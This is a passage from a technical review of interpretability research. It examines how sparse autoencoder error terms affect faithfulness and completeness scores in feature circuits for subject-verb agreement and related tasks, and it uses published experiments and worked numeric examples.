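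One of Li and Subramani's tasks offers a partial check on whether frozen errors can supply the answer. The model reads a sentence about two people and has to complete it with the name of the person who receives something. Ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100 per cent. But when Li and Subramani ablated the top tenth of the features for each example separately, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, which puts its probability below about six in a million. The errors were frozen in that test too, so they could not supply the name without those features. The researchers conclude that the 256 shared features encode the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ from one example to the next.

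### Circuit completeness

A circuit can be faithful and still miss a second mechanism that does the same job. To look for one, Marks and colleagues ablate the circuit, keep everything else, and calculate the faithfulness of what remains:

$$\frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

"Sparse Feature Circuits" defines completeness as the faithfulness score of the rest of the model when the circuit is removed. Despite the name, lower is better. A score of 0 means that the rest of the model can't perform the task without the circuit, and a high score means that something important lies outside the circuit.

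To test the rest of the model, the experimenter normally ablates the circuit's error nodes along with its features. If all errors stay in place instead, the rest of the model keeps those nodes and is more likely to perform the task. In the invented example, suppose the rest of the model reaches an m of 1.4 when the circuit's errors are ablated and 2.2 when they stay. Keeping the errors then raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, which makes the circuit look less complete.

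For the agreement tasks, Marks and colleagues report that ablating a few nodes from a feature circuit eliminates the model's performance, even when all error terms stay in place. With neurons, the same effect took hundreds of nodes in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B. This is good evidence that the error terms and the remaining features can't perform the task without those few features.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the errors do nothing. Suppose that the later layers need both a feature and an error term, and that

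$$m = 1 + 4fe$$

where f and e are both 1 on the clean input and 0 when ablated. The full model scores 5 and the empty circuit 1. Let the circuit consist of the feature alone. If we ablate the feature and leave the error in place, m falls to 1 and the completeness score is a perfect 0. If we keep the feature and ablate the error, m is also 1, so the circuit has a faithfulness of 0. A good completeness score with the errors in place shows that the errors are not sufficient for the behaviour. They may still be necessary, and only a run that ablates them can settle that.

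The measure that Li and Subramani call necessity is similar because they ablate the circuit's features and keep the rest of the model, including its errors. They divide the extra loss of accuracy, compared with ablating random features, by the model's normal accuracy, so a high value corresponds to a low completeness score. The feature circuits scored between 0.57 and 0.75 on addition and three multiple-choice tasks. They scored close to zero on the name task and on a Boolean logic task, where the model's normal accuracy was hardly better than guessing. As in the invented example, these values show what the model loses without the features, but not what it would lose without the errors.

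### Averaging over prompts

Faithfulness is a ratio, so it becomes unstable when its denominator is small. In 2025 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, repeated the evaluation on Gemma-2-2B for agreement across a relative clause. They calculated the score separately for each prompt and found many values far outside the range from 0 to 1. Most came from prompts on which the model's output was uncertain, with m(M) between −1 and 1. The empty circuit's metric, m(∅), was in the same range, so the denominator, m(M) − m(∅), could be close to zero. For example, if m(M) is 0.3 and m(∅) is 0.2, a circuit with a metric of 0.9 gets a score of 7.

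The team then kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts with m(M) above 4. For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, this lowered the mean faithfulness from 0.833 to 0.526. The drop was about 0.3 across circuits of different sizes. The remaining scores had two peaks because the circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the other half. Hardly any prompts scored near the mean of 0.526.

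The filter removed the outliers but also limited the test to prompts where the model is confident, which may explain part of the fall. The team also chose its nodes by attribution patching, whereas Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients. The team did not claim that the original scores were wrong.

The replication also calculated the score in a different order. It took a ratio for each prompt and averaged the ratios, while the definition by Marks and colleagues averages m over the inputs before taking the ratio. Two invented prompts show how much the order can change the score.

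| Prompt | m(C) | m(∅) | m(M) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model confident | 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Model unsure | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.00 |
| Average of the two scores | | | | 2.75 |
| Score of the averages | 1.55 | 0.05 | 2.6 | 0.59 |

Averaging first gives an unsure prompt little weight, because such a prompt contributes little to the denominator. This limits the effect of the outliers, but the average still hides the two peaks. A circuit that recovers all of the model's preference on half of the prompts and none on the rest scores 0.5, the same as a circuit that recovers half on every prompt. Only the scores for individual prompts distinguish these circuits, and they would also show whether the failures occur on the prompts where ablating the errors does the most harm.

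### The replacement value

Circuit scores depend on the ablation method even when there are no error terms. *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) makes the general case, and Li and Subramani cite it for the finding that standard metrics can be fragile.

Zero ablation usually requires a larger circuit than mean ablation to reach the same faithfulness. Suppose a feature has the same strength on every prompt, perhaps because it marks the text as English. Mean ablation leaves it unchanged, so the circuit can omit it. Zero ablation switches it off, so the circuit has to include it and every other feature the task depends on, even those unrelated to whether the subject is singular or plural.

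Li and Subramani used zero ablation in their main experiments and then repeated them with mean ablation, on five models with up to four billion parameters. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97. For neuron circuits, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they chose the neurons. Their general conclusions held, but some individual values changed considerably. In two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, the necessity of one type of neuron circuit fell from 0.48 and 0.49 with zero ablation to 0.39 and 0.36 with mean ablation. Rankings of circuits therefore seem more robust than individual scores.

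Error terms may respond differently to this choice. The comparison did not include them because it covered heads, MLP blocks and neurons, which have no error terms. The direction of an error term varies from one input to the next, so errors can cancel when averaged, whereas a feature's strengths cannot. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) each have length 1, but their mean is zero. Where errors cancel like this, mean ablation amounts to zero ablation.

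Resample ablation replaces a node's value with its value on another input. This avoids the cancellation because the inserted error term has ordinary length, but that term also contains whatever the dictionary missed about the other input. If the other sentence has a subject of the opposite number, the replacement may push the model towards the wrong verb, whereas using the mean error would only remove information about the right one.

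## How much of a model's behaviour passes through the error nodes?

The completeness scores for agreement showed that a model can't do the task without a few key features, even with every error in place. It also loses most of its performance when researchers ablate the residual-stream errors and keep the features. The behaviour therefore depends on both, and no experiment so far has divided it into a share for each. Experiments have shown how much performance a model loses without its errors, which layers' errors matter most, and which features can make up for the loss.

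### Agreement with and without errors

Marks and colleagues built circuits for four kinds of sentence in both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

| Structure | Example | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

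"Sparse Feature Circuits" plots faithfulness against circuit size, lowering the node threshold step by step to obtain larger circuits. On average over the four structures, about 100 nodes explained most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. Neuron circuits needed about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to explain half. These scores again leave out the first third of each circuit.

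The 100 nodes in the feature circuit include error nodes, so that count is not directly comparable with the 1,500 neurons in the neuron circuit. Each error node in Pythia-70M has 512 coordinates, so three of them have 1,536, about as many as the neuron circuit has neurons. The scores without error nodes allow a fairer comparison. Removing the residual-stream errors did far more harm than removing the attention and MLP errors, and it also lowered the highest score that a circuit of any size could reach. Marks and colleagues plot these results and describe them in words, but they do not state how many points of faithfulness are lost when the errors are removed.

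The lower maximum is more informative than the drop at any one size. A small circuit may score badly without errors because it lacks features, and a larger circuit can fix that. But a circuit with every feature and no residual errors is the full model running on reconstructions at those sites. If it still falls short of the full model, the rest of the behaviour depends on something the dictionaries don't provide.

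The annotated graphs for agreement across a relative clause have a faithfulness of 0.21, much lower than that of the plotted circuits. It is a little surprising that 86 nodes explain only a fifth of the performance in Pythia-70M when about 100 explain most of it. The result for 100 nodes is an average over four structures, so agreement across a relative clause may need more nodes than the others.

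Not all of the 0.21 is interpretable. The diagrams show the combined effect of each group of error nodes only as a shade of colour, so readers can see that the errors matter but can't calculate their share. In Gemma-2-2B, some features are also active mainly on the special token that marks the beginning of a text. These features can have large indirect effects, but Marks and colleagues could not interpret them and left them out of the annotation. The share of an effect that passes through features is therefore an upper limit on the share that passes through named features.

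### Good reconstructions can still lose the behaviour

The Pythia-70M dictionaries reconstruct activations well by the usual measure, explaining between 83 and 99 per cent of the variance depending on the site. Marks and colleagues also replaced the activation at a single site with its reconstruction and measured the effect on the model's predictions on general text. The table gives the increase in cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token.

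| Site | Variance explained | Increase in loss from one site |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 96% | 0.17 |
| Attention outputs | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP outputs | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 |

A loss increase of 0.58 multiplies the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 0.56, and an increase of 0.05 multiplies it by 0.95. The residual-stream dictionaries harm the model's predictions far more than the attention dictionaries do, although they explain about as much variance. This fits the agreement results, where removing the residual errors was also the most harmful.

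At individual sites, the variance a dictionary explains has little to do with how much it raises the loss. The attention dictionary at layer 4 explains the least variance, 83 per cent, but raises the loss by only 0.01. The residual dictionary at layer 3 explains 96 per cent but raises the loss by 0.58, the most of any site. Marks and colleagues also found that the MLP dictionary at layer 2 recovers only 88 per cent of the performance lost under zero ablation, the lowest figure for any site, even though it explains 99 per cent of the variance.

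Variance includes everything in the activation, most of which is irrelevant to any particular task. If the subject's number accounts for 2 per cent of the variance in an activation, a dictionary that explains 96 per cent could miss it completely. The losses in the table are also measured at one site at a time, whereas calculating faithfulness without errors means removing the errors at many sites together.

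### Where the errors act in Gemma-2-2B

The AI Safety Camp team that found the outliers in the faithfulness scores also examined the error nodes more closely. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied agreement across a relative clause in Gemma-2-2B, using only prompts on which the model was confident. They focused on the residual-stream errors because removing those had done the most harm in their replication too.

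In a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate", the model has to carry the grammatical number of "girls" past "assistants" to the last word. The circuit that Marks and colleagues published has two pathways for this. In one, features detect the subject's number and promote matching verb forms in general. In the other, features that detect clause boundaries help move the number to the clause's last word. Gemma-2-2B also has features that stay active throughout a plural noun phrase but switch off on a singular noun inside it.

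Kutsyk and colleagues traced the connections of the error nodes in this graph. The most important error nodes are at the last word, "hate", with others at "that". According to the circuit, attention brings the subject's number to the last word at layer 16. The strongest error node, at layer 17, has a strong edge to a "plural subject" feature at layer 18, the most important feature up to that point. Earlier error nodes at the last word mostly influence other error nodes. After layer 18, the error nodes' attribution scores fall sharply and they stop influencing features.

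They took this pattern as a sign that the errors might be intermediate steps in computing the features at layer 18. The scores seem reliable, because at both "that" and "hate" the attribution patching estimates for residual error nodes correlated almost perfectly with exact patching. But a graph of pairwise influences doesn't show whether the model could work without those steps, so they ran an ablation experiment.

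### Removing the errors and restoring features

Kutsyk and colleagues mean-ablated the residual errors at the last word in every layer except the last two, 24 and 25. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then kept the errors ablated and, within a given range of layers, restored the features with the highest attribution scores to their values from the clean run.

| Features restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
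| None | 0.13 |
| The plural-subject feature at layer 18 | no improvement |
| The top 25 at layer 18 | up to 0.6 |
| About 25 at layers 18 and 19 | roughly 0.75 to 0.9, depending on the variant |
| As few as three from layers 16 to 21 | about 1 |

The simplest version of their hypothesis, that the errors exist to compute one feature, is therefore wrong. A version with more features fits the results better, since restoring a few dozen features at layers 18 and 19 recovers most of what the model lost. Restoring features at layers 16 and 17 alone does little. The result held when the team also ablated the errors at "that", provided they restored attention and MLP features as well as residual ones.

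Restoring features worked better when the errors were zero-ablated than when they were mean-ablated. With zero ablation, restoring 100 features from layers 16 to 19 brought faithfulness to 1. The team had expected zero ablation to be harsher, since it should push the activations further from anything the model normally produces. Ablating errors in more layers could also raise faithfulness. With the top 25 features of each layer restored, faithfulness was higher when the team continued ablating to layer 23 than when they stopped at layer 18 or 19. Perhaps the errors left in the later layers, which the model recomputes from damaged activations, pass some of the damage on, and replacing them with their means prevents this. The team did not test that explanation.

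The main experiment left the errors at the last two layers, 24 and 25, in place, so a faithfulness of about 1 after restoration does not mean that the features can produce the full behaviour without any errors. Restoring features from layer 21 could make up for the loss of the layer-24 error, but nothing the team tried could make up for the loss of the layer-25 error. The layer-25 error is the last one before the output, so it can affect the verb without passing through any later feature.

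### Why restoration is not proof

Restoring a feature means writing its value from the clean run into a damaged run. Later layers then receive that clean information, whichever route normally delivers it. For example, restoring a late feature that represents "plural subject" will help the model choose a plural verb, even if the errors can influence that choice in other ways.

Three invented models illustrate the test's limits. In each, an error term e and a feature f are both 1 in the clean run and 0 when ablated, and m is 4 in the clean run.

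| How the model works | Ablate e | Ablate e, restore f | Ablate f, keep e |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = e and m = 4f | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| f = e and m = 4 · max(f, e) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| f does not depend on e, and m = 4fe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first model, the error affects the behaviour only through the feature. In the second, it feeds the feature but could also produce the behaviour alone. Restoring the feature gives the same result in both models, so it can't distinguish them. It does rule out the third model, in which the behaviour requires the error and the feature together, because there the feature never changed and restoring it does nothing.

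The first two models differ in the last column. The completeness test with all errors in place was an experiment of that kind, and the language model failed in it. Together, the two experiments favour the first model, in which most of the errors' effect reaches the verb through later features. They differ in scope, though. Marks and colleagues ablated nodes from their own circuits on four structures, whereas the restoration experiment covers one structure and, for most of its evidence, one word position. A faithfulness of 0.75 to 0.9 at layers 18 and 19 is also consistent with a smaller direct path.

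Even if the first model is right, "the error feeds the feature" can mean either that the error term contains the subject's number or that it only keeps the activation in a state that later layers can process. Patching is more informative here than ablation. Replacing an error term with its value from the sentence with the opposite number shifts the model's preference towards the other verb, so at least some of the error terms must contain information about the particular sentence. Kutsyk and colleagues offer a hypothesis about how the error terms encode this information, but no firm result.

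A more direct test would measure the features at layers 18 and 19 while the errors are ablated. If the errors are steps in computing those features, the features' activations should fall towards the mean by roughly the amount needed to explain the lost faithfulness.

### Narrow and wide windows

To find out which errors cause the damage, Kutsyk and colleagues mean-ablated the errors in a sliding window of four neighbouring layers, without restoring anything. The errors in layers 14 to 17 mattered most. Windows in the first ten layers left faithfulness between 0.8 and 1, and windows that began at layer 18 or later had very little effect.

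Wider windows reduced faithfulness much more. When the team ablated eight layers at a time, faithfulness fell furthest, to about 0.3, for layers 11 to 18. When they started at layer 0 and kept adding layers, it fell mostly gradually, apart from a sharp drop at layer 18, and reached zero only once the window extended into the late layers.

For comparison, a group of features was also ablated in each layer, chosen so that their attribution scores matched or slightly exceeded that of the error node. In the early and middle layers, ablating these features hurt the model less than ablating the errors. With eight-layer windows, ablating the errors did more harm than ablating even the top ten features of each layer, although those features had a higher total score. Attribution scores may therefore understate what errors contribute when several are ablated at once.

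Error nodes and features can't be compared perfectly fairly, because an error term is a whole vector and a feature is a single number, and few features at the last word have much effect in the early and middle layers. Kutsyk and colleagues say a proper control would be an error node made up of known features, which does not exist. They also consider the ablation results too noisy to establish that errors behave differently in kind from features.

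Without restoration, zero-ablating the errors hurt the model more than mean-ablating them, but the choice of ablation made little difference for features. A mean error still contains whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a relative clause has just ended. The team therefore takes this gap as rough evidence that much of the information in the errors concerns the task in general.

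All of these experiments are subject to self-repair, in which other components compensate for the ones that the experimenter has disabled. For example, if the errors at layers 12 and 16 both help to deliver the same information, ablating either may lower faithfulness by 0.1 because the other compensates, while ablating both may lower it by 0.7. Testing them one at a time and adding the effects would give a combined contribution of only 0.2. Self-repair could therefore explain why the team found mild effects for narrow windows and severe ones for wide windows, although it isn't the only possible cause. It also makes the late windows harder to interpret. Their small effect suggests that little of the behaviour runs through the late errors alone, but features could be compensating for them.

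Kutsyk and colleagues present their results as preliminary and partial. They used one model, one set of dictionaries and one sentence structure, and chose which features to restore by attribution patching. The figure of 0.13 is good evidence that this model needs its last-word errors for this task. It doesn't show that 87 per cent of the behaviour passes through errors, because a similar subtraction for the features would give a similar number, and the two would add up to far more than 100 per cent.

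### Other tasks

Marks and colleagues ran another experiment that bears on the errors, although they designed it for a different purpose. They trained classifiers on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could learn gender instead of profession. Then, using a method they call SHIFT, they inspected the circuits and zero-ablated the features that looked irrelevant to profession, which were 55 of 67 in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B.

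On balanced test data, where a classifier that ignores gender would match it half the time, the results were as follows.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that match gender, before | 87.4% | 81.9% |
| After removing the features | 54.0% | 51.5% |
| After also retraining the classifier | 52.0% | 52.4% |

SHIFT eliminated nearly all of the unwanted behaviour by removing only features and leaving the error terms in place. If the errors had carried gender in a form that the classifier could easily use, its predictions would have stayed closer to gender. Retraining is a stronger check because it used the original biased biographies, where gender predicts the label perfectly, so the classifier could have relearned gender from whatever remained. It learned the profession instead, with an accuracy of 93.1 per cent in Pythia-70M and 95.0 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. The errors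 may still contain gender in a weaker form than the profession, and the experiment does not measure how much predicting the profession depends on them.

Studies of larger tasks have produced less information about errors. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Gemma-1 2B in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. For instance, after "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the model should continue with "slow". Their tasks also included translation, naming capitals and changing verb tense. They used SAEs for the residual stream and attention outputs and transcoders for the MLP layers, and they considered both error nodes and features for inclusion in the circuit.

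Kharlapenko and colleagues found that circuits of 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of 0.6. They don't report what share of those nodes were error nodes, or the score with the errors removed, so we can't tell how much of the 0.6 depends on them. The score is also hard to compare with the agreement results, because the study used zero ablation and searched only layers 10 to 17 of 18. This restriction was partly due to poor estimates of indirect effects before layer 6. When the ablation was confined to layers 11 and 12, between 10 and 60 nodes were enough for the same score. Ablating fewer layers leaves more of the model intact, including whatever the dictionaries for the other layers would have missed.

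A side result from Kharlapenko and colleagues concerns reconstruction error. They averaged the residual stream at the arrow tokens of many prompts for one task to get a "task vector". Adding this vector to the model's activations makes the model perform the task without any examples. An SAE's reconstructions of these vectors were noticeably less effective, so the error contained part of what made the vectors work. They attribute this partly to the vectors being averages, whereas the SAE was trained on single activations.

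They then kept the dictionary but adjusted the feature strengths directly to improve performance on the task, with a penalty for using many features. In Gemma-1 2B the new vectors worked about as well as the originals up to layer 14, and across several models they used 50 to 80 per cent fewer features than the SAE's encoding. The dictionary thus already had suitable directions, but the encoder gave them poor strengths, so a large error effect need not mean that the dictionary lacks the relevant features. However, the adjusted vectors may produce the right answer through a different mechanism from the originals, since the procedure optimises for task performance and not closeness to the original vectors.

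A circuit can also fail for reasons unrelated to reconstruction error. In one spelling task for a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the prompt gives the first letters of some words and ends with a word that begins with E. Over 5,000 prompts, two features of the layer-5 residual SAE had average attributions about ten times higher than any others, so a small circuit would keep those two. But on about 20 per cent of the prompts, a different feature had the highest attribution.

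The replacement was rarely a near-copy of the main features. Its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either of them in only 6 per cent of these cases, whereas nearly a quarter of all features in the dictionary exceeded that threshold. A feature for a particular word may be taking over from the general feature for the letter. The experiment did not measure the error term, so it provides no estimate of the errors' share on this task. It does show that averaging can drop a named feature that is decisive on a particular prompt. The resulting loss of faithfulness would look the same as a loss caused by missing errors.

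## What do the error terms contain?

If ablating an error term makes a model worse at subject-verb agreement, one possible reason is that the error contains a variable the model computes and uses, such as some information about the subject's number, for which the dictionary has no feature. In that case, the circuit lacks a real mediator, and a better dictionary might find it.

The damage from removing an error term may also come from the dictionary's own mistakes. Suppose the true activation is 4p, where p is the direction for "plural", and the SAE reconstructs it as 3p + q, where q is the direction of a feature unrelated to the sentence. The error term is then p − q. Without it, the later layers receive too little of p and one unit of q, which the model never computed. If q affects the verb, the error node will look like an important mediator, although part of its effect comes only from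 cancelling q.

### SAE errors and random errors

Wes Gurnee raised this worry in 2024 with a test on GPT-2 small. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) single out the test as especially relevant to their study of error terms. Gurnee replaced an activation with its SAE reconstruction and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. For comparison, he replaced the same activation with a random vector as far from it as the reconstruction was. If only the size of an error mattered, both replacements would change the probabilities by about the same amount.

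Gurnee measured the change in output over two million tokens of text using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors, depending on the layer. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Gurnee checked two simple explanations for why SAE errors do more harm than random ones. SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, but correcting their length did not close the gap. SAE errors might also compound across token positions in a way that random errors would not, but the gap in the residual stream remained when he replaced the activation at a single position. The gap varied a lot from token to token. When he drew 500 random vectors for each of several tokens, some reconstructions did no more harm than a typical random vector, while others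 did far more.

Geometry explains some of the gap. Activations in GPT-2 small have 768 coordinates, so a random error of length 1 typically has a component of about 0.036 along any given direction, while an error of the same length that lies along a feature has a component of 1 along it. One reader of Gurnee's results argued that the gap was therefore a good sign. On this view, an SAE that finds the right directions but sets their strengths slightly wrong will make errors along directions that later layers respond to, whereas those layers filter out random noise. Gurnee replied that every reconstruction should then be unusually harmful, which he did not see. Another reader suggested that the reconstructions lacked some features entirely. Gurnee thought something like that was likely, and suspected that the missing features were ones active on many tokens, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

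The weak point of Gurnee's test was its baseline. Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappeared when Heimersheim, in separate studies with Mendel and with Lee, used a perturbation along the difference between two real activations as the baseline instead. Such a difference consists of directions that the model uses, so SAE errors seem to be about as harmful as other changes along those directions. Gurnee's test still shows that the length of an error is a poor guide to its effect, but it doesn't show whether the dictionary omitted a direction or gave it the wrong strength.

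### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by asking how much of the error one can predict from the activation with a single matrix:

$$\varepsilon(x) = Bx + c + \eta(x)$$

The linear error is Bx + c, where the matrix B and the constant c are chosen to fit the reconstruction error as closely as possible over many tokens. The nonlinear error η(x) is whatever remains.

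A two-coordinate example shows why this might help. If a dictionary reproduces the first coordinate of an activation but has no feature for the second, the error is (0, x₂), which a matrix can extract perfectly from the activation. If the dictionary instead has a feature for the second coordinate but activates it only when that coordinate exceeds 1, the error equals x₂ up to that threshold and zero above it, which no matrix can reproduce for all activations. Missing directions therefore tend to produce linear error, while the SAE's selection of which features to activate tends to produce nonlinear error.

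Engels and colleagues fitted the matrix on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000, using existing SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The linear part explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance of the error vector, typically about half. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, and a linear function of the activation explained 70 to 95 per cent of its variance. The error would also be perfectly linear if every reconstruction were 10 per cent too short, so they checked for this. In that case the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the measured similarity was about 0.5.

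When the SAEs had more features in total but about the same number active per token, the linear error shrank. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and fell somewhat at other layers. Allowing more features to be active on each token did reduce the nonlinear error. Extrapolating from their curves, Engels and colleagues expect some linear error to remain however wide the dictionary becomes.

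They treat the error as a sum of three things: features that the dictionary has not learned, a dense component that no small set of directions can represent, and mistakes introduced by the SAE. They attribute the linear error mostly to unlearned features and the dense component, and the nonlinear error mostly to the SAE's mistakes. To test this, they treated SAE reconstructions as if they were the original activations and added known amounts of noise, either before the SAE to imitate a dense component or after it to imitate mistakes. Their estimates of the two amounts correlated with the true ones at 0.98 and 0.90. The method failed on artificial activations built from random directions, so its success depends on real activations resembling the reconstructions.

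Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though not very strongly. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. If the linear error consisted mainly of features that a larger dictionary would learn, one might expect a new SAE to explain more than 46 per cent of it.

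The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the researchers ran the model on reconstructions and added back one part of the error at a time. Each part recovered a share of the lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear part. This recovery doesn't prove that the nonlinear error contains information of its own, because adding back p − q, as in the example at the start of this section, repairs the activation partly by removing q, which came from the dictionary.

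Engels and colleagues also tried to shrink the nonlinear error by replacing the SAE's encoder with a slower search for the best feature strengths, using the same dictionary and the same number of active features. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. If the nonlinear error does come from the SAE, much of it must therefore come from the dictionary's directions or the limit on how many can be active, rather than from poorly chosen strengths.

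Their most direct result for circuit analysis is that reconstructions from earlier attention, MLP and residual sites predicted 6 to 10 per cent of a later error. Named features therefore account, at least statistically, for a small part of what enters an error node, but most of it remains unexplained.

### Six possible contents

For a circuit, the most important property of the error is how changing it affects the verb. The table gives the effects expected if the error term contained only one kind of thing. "Swapping" means replacing the error with its value from the sentence whose subject has the opposite number.

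| Content of the error | Swapping the error | Ablating the error |
|---|---|---|
| Features the dictionary has not learned | Shifts the verb if one of them encodes number | Removes that information |
| Dense or multidimensional features | Shifts the verb if they encode number | Removes that information |
| Absorbed features | No effect | No effect |
| Features still under construction across layers | Shifts the verb in the layers before they are complete | Prevents later features from forming |
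| Part of the strength of a named feature | Shifts the verb | Leaves the named feature too weak |
| A correction that keeps the activation normal | No consistent shift towards the other verb | Damages the model generally |

Training with the usual loss leaves weak features in the error term. For one feature with true strength a and dictionary strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. The best f is a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 0.4 ends up entirely in the error, however often it occurs. A larger dictionary can help with features that are strong but rare, but it won't help with one this weak.

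The AI Safety Camp team doubted that unlearned features could explain the SAE errors on verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B. The error nodes form a long chain through the layers, so about a dozen consecutive SAEs would have had to miss the same feature, even though verb agreement is extremely common. But these SAEs share a design and a training objective. If information about grammatical number is weak in one layer's activations, it may well be weak in the next, and the same penalty would remove it each time.

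Dense features are active on a large share of tokens, so they use up the sparsity budget almost everywhere. Multidimensional features need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. Suppose a concept occupies a circle of radius 0.6 and the dictionary's only features point in the two directions along each axis. With λ = 1, a point on an axis gets a strength of 0.1. A point halfway between the axes has a coordinate of about 0.42 on each axis, both below the cutoff of 0.5, so the whole vector goes into the error. A reader of the AI Safety Camp results proposed that the missing agreement information is also weak and spread over several dimensions, so that representing it would take many features and hardly improve the reconstruction.

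Absorption is different because it can happen even when the reconstruction is perfect. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes what happens when one feature is active only if a more general one is too. For example, the word "short" always begins with S, so a dictionary that kept the two concepts separate would use two features for it, "short" and "starts with S". If both have strength 1 and are at right angles, the penalty is 2λ. A single merged feature in the combined direction reproduces the same vector with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the merged feature, and "starts with S" does not activate on "short".

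Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial dataset, where the SAE merged the two directions and left no error. They then found a real case in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. The feature that is active on most words beginning with S was inactive on "short", and a feature for the word itself had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling answer. That effect vanished when they removed the "starts with S" direction from the word's feature. So the number of a subject might pass through a feature for "girls" instead of one for plural nouns, and studying the error terms would not reveal this. In the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested, absorption became more common with larger dictionaries and greater sparsity. A larger dictionary can therefore have smaller errors but less reliable feature names.

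The AI Safety Camp team preferred another explanation, based on an idea from researchers at Anthropic called cross-layer superposition. Several layers may compute a feature together, each adding a part of it to the residual stream. On this account, the SAEs detect "plural subject" only once it is complete, around layer 18, and the earlier parts end up in the error terms. The restoration experiment fits this reasonably well, although it took about 25 features rather than the one the team had expected. To look for the partial features, the team trained crosscoders, dictionaries whose features span several layers, but the training failed, with too many features never becoming active.

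Cross-layer superposition may explain what the missing information is for, but we still need one of the other explanations to account for why the SAE missed it. A feature only partly computed by layer 14 is still a direction in the layer-14 activations, so an SAE trained on those activations could learn it if it were strong and sparse enough.

### Patching and the choice of verb

The last row of the table gives the least interesting possibility, which a reader of the AI Safety Camp results also raised: the errors only keep the activations normal. If so, restoring the later features by hand would still repair the behaviour, as it did. The reader suggested repeating the experiment with the linear and nonlinear errors separately, and thought this explanation would probably be right if only the nonlinear error mattered.

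A member of the team replied that patching the error nodes raised the other verb's score, which suggested that the errors held information about the particular sentence. The reader agreed that this made his explanation much weaker, but thought both could be true.

A single patched sentence would not be conclusive evidence for that reply. In the running example, m is −2.3 for "The teacher". An error from another sentence might simply disrupt the model's computation and bring m closer to zero, which would look like a shift towards "are" even if the new error contained no information about number. A good control would be to swap in the error from another singular sentence. If the errors encode number, m should hardly move, but if the shift comes from a mismatch between the error and the reconstruction, m should again move towards zero.

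The averages are more convincing because each error node's attribution score is averaged over many sentence pairs, so differences unrelated to number would mostly cancel. The scores of the important error nodes were well away from zero and agreed closely with exact patching. The errors must therefore differ systematically between singular and plural sentences. This rules out a pure correction, and it rules out absorption as the explanation for these nodes.

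An error node can have a causal effect even when the dictionary has not missed a feature. Suppose that "plural" has a true strength of 3 on "girls" and 0 on "girl", and that the sparsity coefficient λ is 1. The SAE gives activations of 2.5 and 0, so the errors contain 0.5 and 0 units of the plural direction. If the later layers respond linearly, one sixth of the effect passes through the error node. Swapping the error then shifts the verb in the right direction, even though the model has only one variable for number and the circuit already includes it.

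Separating the linear from the nonlinear error would not reveal this case either. With only two values, the error is exactly one sixth of the true strength, so a matrix can predict it perfectly and the regression would count it as linear. A more direct test would compare the error difference with the directions of the features already in the circuit. This test seems worth running because, for Kharlapenko and colleagues' task vectors, the dictionary had suitable directions but the encoder assigned them poor strengths.

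The AI Safety Camp team also tried to read information from the errors with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. They used statements about cities from two speakers, Alice and Bob, and trained the probes to identify properties such as the speaker and whether the statement was true. Probes on the error terms did better than probes on the full activations at first, but this advantage disappeared when the team used a better training method. The errors contained readable information, but so did the reconstructions, and a probe's success doesn't show that later layers use that information. When the team pushed activations along the probes' directions for truth, the direction from the error terms had less influence on the model's answer.

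### When a small change reshuffles the error

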